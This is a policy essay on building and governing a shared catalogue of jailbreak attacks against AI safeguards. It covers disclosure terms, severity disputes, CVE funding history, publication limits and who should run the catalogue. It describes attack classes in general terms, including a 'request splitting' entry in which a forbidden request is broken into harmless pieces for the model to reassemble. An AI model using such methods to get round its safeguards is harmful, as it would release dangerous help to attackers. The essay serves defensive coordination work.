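Anthropic has promised to begin temporary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as their severity is confirmed. It therefore matters who confirms it, and at present that is usually the developer. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, and co-authors, says that AI companies listen to outside testers but contest the severity of their findings, decide alone when to update safeguards and don't guarantee to act at all. FAR.AI tests models for many of these companies before release, so testers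 with fewer connections probably can't expect better treatment.

Developers can reasonably reply that they hold the logs and know which safeguards were switched on, and that a tester whose bounty depends on the rating has a reason to exaggerate. But developers also have a reason to play the finding down. A Resilient Cyber article argues that a scale owned by AI companies will lack credibility, and would prefer that it belong to a body such as OWASP, which is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article's author helped found that project and admits to being biased.

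A government could decide instead. CAISI has the technical staff, and Anthropic has offered government partners earlier access to its strongest models and prompt warning of significant jailbreaks. An official referee would also have no product to sell. But the June order came before anyone had finished testing how much the jailbreak added, and a department that has just taken a product off the market may be reluctant to call the finding trivial.

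According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, with the self-regulator for American brokers as its model. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. It could be a good place to settle disagreements between two developers, but an outside tester with a complaint against one of them would have less reason to trust it.

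Much of the disagreement may not need a judge, because capability gain is mostly testable. An independent laboratory can give the same task to a fixed set of widely available models, with no more hints than the jailbroken model had. The other three axes leave more room for opinion. If the developer and the tester still disagree about them, the record can show both ratings for each axis, with the name of each scorer. Vulnerability records already do something similar when a vendor and the NVD choose different CWE labels.

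While a dispute continues, a developer should act on the higher rating when the precaution is minor and easy to undo, such as a temporarily stricter classifier. The higher rating should count only once somebody outside the tester's team has reproduced the jailbreak, because otherwise anyone could trigger new blocks by making an inflated claim. Suspending a model for every user is much more drastic and, except in an emergency, should wait for the laboratory's result.

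## Maintaining and governing a community standard

A shared taxonomy needs a steward to test proposed entries, number them, publish versions and answer people who disagree. The steward needs money and a steady supply of cases, and neither is easy to get. In April 2025 the US government came within a day of letting its funding for CVE lapse, and AI developers require many of the people who find jailbreaks to keep their findings secret.

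### From a proposal to a permanent number

The CVE Program has separate web forms for different requests, such as asking for a CVE number or reporting that a number is already in use but its record isn't public yet. A catalogue of attacks on AI safeguards needs at least two forms, one for new attacks and one for corrections, because a curator can fix a definition in minutes but may need days to test an attack.

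The form for new attacks should ask for:

- a description that a stranger could work from
- the nearest existing entry, and why it doesn't fit
- the date and model version of each test
- the name to credit
- how much the steward may publish

Working prompts should go through a separate encrypted channel.

One curator can check within two weeks whether a proposal is in scope and whether it duplicates an existing entry. If it passes, a second curator runs the comparison tests and a panel of about five outsiders decides whether to accept it. Anyone who works for an affected company should recuse themselves. The panel should publish its reasons even when it rejects a proposal, in a searchable form, so that others can avoid proposing the same thing.

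Duplicates make it harder to decide who gets credit. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board discussed this problem in August in connection with vulnerabilities that people find with AI, and asked a small group to review the rules. Assigning credit is easier in a catalogue of methods, which can list every independent finder with dates. A second discovery is also evidence that the attack works.

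An attack's ID should carry no meaning. If every role-play attack had an ID beginning with "RP", curators couldn't move one to another class without changing its ID or leaving a misleading one. Curators should also never reuse an ID, although MITRE did so when it split Defense Evasion. The CVE program is strict about this even with unused IDs. When an organisation loses its authority to assign IDs, the program takes back the unused ones and marks them as rejected.

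Retired entries should stay at the same web address, with the old definition, the date and reason for retirement, and any replacement. The data file should also distinguish merged entries from split ones. Software can relabel old cases automatically if curators merge stage plays into fiction, but somebody has to review the old fiction cases if curators split off poems.

Two scheduled versions a year are probably enough, each with a public draft a month earlier. An urgent new attack can get a number between versions, as long as nothing else changes. Each entry should also come in a format that software can read. For the attack on Alder, the main fields might be:

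| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number | SA-0017 |
| Name | Request splitting |
| Also known as | Narrative decomposition; multi-part questions |
| Status | Active since version 1.0 |
| Definition | The attacker breaks a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model put them together |
| Evidence | Demonstrated; independently reproduced |
| Nearest entries elsewhere | NISTAML.018, March 2025 (much broader); MLCommons fragment assembly, February 2026 (narrower, one message only) |
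| Merged into this entry | SA-0009 |
| Restricted file | Yes |

### How much work this takes

Public evidence of how much labour a community standard needs is indirect. ATT&CK's April 2026 release credited about sixty contributors, and six months later the Enterprise catalogue had a net gain of only nine entries, so much of the work evidently goes into maintaining old entries. CVE's August minutes list six people on MITRE's CVE team, besides the board, but the list shows only who might attend a meeting. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* puts the value of MITRE's CVE contract at $57.8 million. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of a catalogue with perhaps fifty entries, because CVE covers hundreds of thousands of vulnerabilities.

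A rough estimate for a small catalogue has to start from guesses, which a steward should replace with its own records after a year.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Checking proposals | 120 at 2 hours each | 240 |
| Reproducing attacks and running comparison tests | 40 at 20 hours each | 800 |
| Preparing versions | 2 at 150 hours each | 300 |
| Updating crosswalks | 12 checks at 10 hours each | 120 |
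| Testing coder agreement | 1 test | 160 |
| Maintaining software and securing restricted files | – | 400 |
| Answering users, holding meetings and hearing appeals | 10 hours a week for 48 weeks | 480 |
| **Total** | | **2,500** |

At 1,600 working hours a year each, that is about one and a half people. Two would leave little room for illness or a busy month, so three is safer. If each costs $200,000 a year including overheads, the steward needs about $600,000 a year, plus the cost of running the models.

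The number of proposals matters most. If it tripled and curators still had to test a third of them, the total would rise to 4,580 hours, or the work of nearly three people with no slack. This could easily happen, since AI makes it easier to find attacks and write them up. CVE already faces a surge of records. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that CISA published a plan in September to improve the quality of CVE records, but experts were sceptical, partly because the agency hadn't released the baseline figures needed to judge progress.

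### The day CVE's money nearly ran out

On April 15, 2025, MITRE confirmed that federal funding for CVE would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The threatened lapse also affected CWE. MITRE said in a statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2025) that it had found "incremental funding to keep the programs operational" and remained committed to both.

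The extension lasted only 11 months, and others made their own plans. Some of CVE's board members set up a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to look for ways to run the program without relying on one government. Luxembourg's incident response centre launched a decentralised numbering system, as The Stack reported, and ENISA developed an identification scheme for the EU. VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered.

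The immediate danger to the CVE program's funding has passed. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract in early 2026, and that the program seems to have moved from leftover money to a protected line in CISA's budget. But the terms are secret, and MITRE refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract. One insider called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number".

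Governance has changed less. CISA funds the CVE program, MITRE runs it and has the final say, and a board of 21 full members and three liaisons mostly advises. Board member Tod Beardsley, writing for the security company runZero, says he is desperate for the authority to make MITRE update the program's website and improve its records. He also describes the funding as year to year, so the protected budget line may be less secure than it sounds.

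An amendment proposed for the 2027 defence bill would write the CVE program into law under CISA. It would cap the board at 15 members, most of them appointed by CISA's director, who could remove them only for specific causes such as neglect of duty. The program's funding would no longer expire at the end of a financial year, and CISA could accept voluntary foreign contributions. Beardsley likes much of this but worries that overt US control could push other countries towards their own numbering systems.

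The House passed its version of the bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Ripon Advance, *Several Calvert-led priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Senate's draft didn't mention CVE when Beardsley wrote, so the amendment would also have to survive negotiations between the two chambers. CISA sees value in a firmer legal basis for the program but has warned against rules that would stop it from adapting (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

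CWE's position is harder to judge. MITRE still runs it and released version 5.0 in October, but neither CSO Online's account of the new contract nor Beardsley's account of the amendment mentions CWE. It may not be secure even if CVE is, and a new list of AI attacks would have a weaker claim on the same budget than either.

Preparing for the loss of a funder costs a steward less than recovering from it. The steward should have at least three funders, with none providing more than 40% of its funding, and keep a year's costs in reserve. An open licence and complete copies held elsewhere would let another organisation maintain the classification if the steward closed. If two organisations did so, they may assign the same number, such as SA-0101, to different attacks, so the charter should name one successor with the sole right to assign new numbers.

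### Where the cases would come from

Developers have the best cases because they hold the logs. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information under the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that they had exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks and used them to improve their safeguards. The Forum gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks were exchanged.

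The maintainers of a public catalogue couldn't simply ask the Frontier Model Forum for copies of the jailbreaks in its repositories. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May, lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including testing models, improving safeguards and safety research, but publication isn't one of them. The Forum could still contribute without breaking confidences by labelling each jailbreak with its catalogue number and publishing the count for each number.

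Bug bounties are the other obvious source, but their terms restrict what testers can share. In their essay on jailbreak disclosure, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, report that OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and it is unclear whether a tester may warn a second company whose model has the same problem.

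Other developers are even harder to reach. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. Google says a disclosure programme is unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried Google's alternative, the feedback buttons in the product, but found that they could report a bad answer and had no way to describe a jailbreak method.

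They suggest that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence, because a written record of a known danger could later help prove negligence. This is plausible but hard to test, since an understaffed safety team would be just as quiet. Both authors look for jailbreaks themselves, so they see the problem from the tester's side.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 offers better terms. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. A catalogue's maintainers should start by asking for cases from programmes like this one.

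A common form would make those cases easier to use. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposes a standard AI Flaw Report. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel explain that the report includes the system, the time, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates and tags to help set priorities. For a flaw in a model's answers, they also recommend stating how often the bad answer appears. The catalogue number could be one of the tags, and a developer could check its logs and add what each safeguard did.

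The paper also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone affected, since a flaw in one model often exists in others. Birch would have heard about the split-request attack in June if such a centre had existed and Alder's tester had used it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want a similar clearinghouse that would also grade severity, set a limited period of secrecy and pay bounties from a common fund. CERT/CC has coordinated disclosure for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into CERT/CC's process, though it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

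### Protecting the people who report

Testing a model for jailbreaks usually breaks its terms of use. Longpre and Appel note that broad bans on "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection can deter honest researchers. They want developers to offer safe harbour, a commitment not to take legal action without evidence that the researcher broke the rules for testing. Some companies already promise this for ordinary security research, but the promise may not apply to jailbreaks if the company's programme excludes them.

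A steward can't grant safe harbour for someone else's product, but it can list which developers offer it, accept anonymous reports and store only the information it needs about a reporter. It can also refuse cases obtained by attacking other people's accounts, which no sensible safe harbour would cover.

The US law that shields companies from some liability when they share cyber threat information expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The law dates from 2015, years before people began jailbreaking chatbots, so a steward should get legal advice before telling contributors that it covers them.

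### How much to publish

Publishing the full classification would help the largest number of defenders, but it would also give attackers the same organized material. A small company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model could test it against every entry, and any researcher could check whether the classes make sense.

How much publishing an attack technique helps attackers depends on what they already know. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite a report that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and the universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's July test came from combining simple public techniques. Hiding the fact that role-play sometimes works would protect nobody. Publishing a new prompt that reliably produces instructions for a weapon is riskier, because people could use it until the developer fixes the problem. The developer of a downloadable model can't fix the copies people already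 have.

Sharing only among developers avoids most of this risk and lets companies exchange complete prompts quickly. The Forum says some of the tools it develops are too sensitive to release. But the members would not include Alder, Birch, a hospital that runs a chatbot, or a student who finds a jailbreak. Regulators and researchers would have to trust six companies to classify attacks on their own products.

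The best compromise is to publish each attack class's name, aliases, definition, evidence labels and suitable defences, and to keep working prompts, exact combinations and recent success rates against named models in the restricted file. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want similar terms in NDAs, which would cover full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait.

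The main difficulty is that an entry must describe an attack in enough detail for a second team to reproduce it, and an attacker could use the same description. The steward should therefore write a public description with only enough detail for someone to recognise the attack, and a restricted one that can explain how to carry it out. Asking coders to classify attacks using only the public descriptions would show whether they are detailed enough.

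Restricting access also creates gatekeepers. Small companies should be able to apply on the same terms as large ones, and the steward should publish how many applications it refuses. If even the name of a new class of attack would reveal too much, the steward can assign it a number and withhold everything else for 90 days. Extending that period should require a vote, because otherwise the details could easily stay secret permanently.

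### Who should run it

The ratings below are judgements, and the column for cases concerns what each candidate could probably obtain now.

| Candidate | Independence | Expertise | Access to cases | Money | International acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Fair | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| NIST | Fair | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| OWASP | Strong | Fair | Weak | Weak | Strong |
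| MLCommons | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Frontier Model Forum | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| New body | Strong | Weak at first | Weak | Weak | Unknown |

MITRE knows more than anyone about running catalogues like this, including how they go wrong. It sells no AI models, and companies already submit cases to its ATLAS catalogue. The main objections are that it depends on US agencies and tends to keep the final decision for itself. CSO Online reports that some Europeans don't want to send technical data to a programme funded by the US government.

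**NIST** could give the taxonomy official standing, and the government's testers see models that few outsiders do. But NIST is slow to make revisions, and it left a known error in its index to fix in a later edition. Its vulnerability database also had serious problems in 2025. Developers may also hesitate to send embarrassing cases to NIST's parent agency, the Commerce Department, which put Fable 5 under export controls.

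**OWASP** is open to volunteers anywhere, and no AI developer controls it. Its lists reach programmers who build ordinary applications, a group easily overlooked in discussions of frontier models. Volunteers are well suited to reviewing entries, but less suited to guarding restricted files or running hundreds of tests before a deadline.

**MLCommons** already has a careful taxonomy and a benchmark that uses it, so it could keep the names and tests consistent. However, it designed its classes around single prompts and might resist changes that make its benchmark results harder to compare from year to year.

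The Frontier Model Forum has the cases, the experts and a working legal agreement, but it is a poor choice to make the final decision because its members would be classifying failures of their own safeguards. All six members are also American or American-owned, so the forum does not include the Chinese developers that now make the best downloadable models.

A **new independent body** could have a balanced board and several funders from the start, but it would spend much of its first year hiring people and opening bank accounts. Interest in it may also fade once a crisis passes, since the CVE Foundation began to reconsider its next steps when CVE's funding seemed safe.

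MITRE is probably the best operator if it accepts conditions it hasn't accepted for CVE. An outside board, with members from several countries and only a minority of them from AI developers, should make the final decision on entries. The contract should be public and the money come from several sources. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense might be a suitable home. If MITRE refuses, OWASP with a small paid staff is the next best choice. Either organization would still need the Forum to supply cases.

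### Why developers would use it

The easiest place to start is adding the classification's category numbers to bug bounty forms. This takes the developer almost no work. Testers pick a category from a menu, and the triage team can use its number to search for earlier reports. The menu should include "not sure" so that testers who can't identify the category don't default to "prompt injection".

Benchmarks can spread the class numbers among researchers, much as the NVD did with CWE. System cards are the documents developers publish about a new model's tests and risks. They could then list which classes the developer tried and how many attempts it made at each, so readers could see what it left out.

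Buyers have more power than either. A bank choosing a chatbot could require the supplier to report its tests by class. It should ask for the results and a list of untested classes rather than a coverage percentage, which suppliers would raise by covering the easy entries, as security vendors did with ATT&CK.

Regulation would work fastest, but it should wait until the classes have passed their tests. A law that copied version 1.0 into its text would be hard to update, so any law should refer to the current version and allow a transition period. Regulators should keep compulsory incident reports separate from voluntary contributions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report.

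Developers do not want to be alone in publishing their failures. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that companies promise to join a common severity scheme if their competitors do. The same kind of promise would suit the taxonomy. For example, each company could agree to publish its results by class once three others have agreed to do so.

### The first year

The plan assumes that the three staff and at least two funders are in place, which could itself take several months.

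| Months | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Appoint the board, sign a public contract, choose the open licence and name a successor | A published charter |
| 2–3 | Write 20 to 30 entries, reusing MLCommons's classes where they fit, and build the crosswalk | A draft codebook |
| 4 | Have outsiders label 100 attacks, then revise the rules and repeat with fresh ones | Agreement figures for each class |
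| 5 | Publish a draft and try the numbers on two bounty forms | Comments, and real cases from outside |
| 6 | Release version 1.0 with predictions of which defence works best against each class | Frozen classes and a data file |
| 7–9 | Decide proposals, open the restricted files to approved defenders and collect new attacks | Published decisions, including rejections |
| 10 | Test the frozen classes on the new attacks and offer the methods to ATLAS | Results, whether good or bad |
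| 11 | Publish a draft of version 1.1 and find a third funder | A month of public comment |
| 12 | Release version 1.1 with the hours spent on each task | A decision to continue, hand over or stop |

The board should agree in its first month on the conditions under which it would shut down. If by the end of the year nobody outside the project has used the numbers to route a report, choose a test or repair a safeguard, the board should give its aliases and test results to ATLAS and close.
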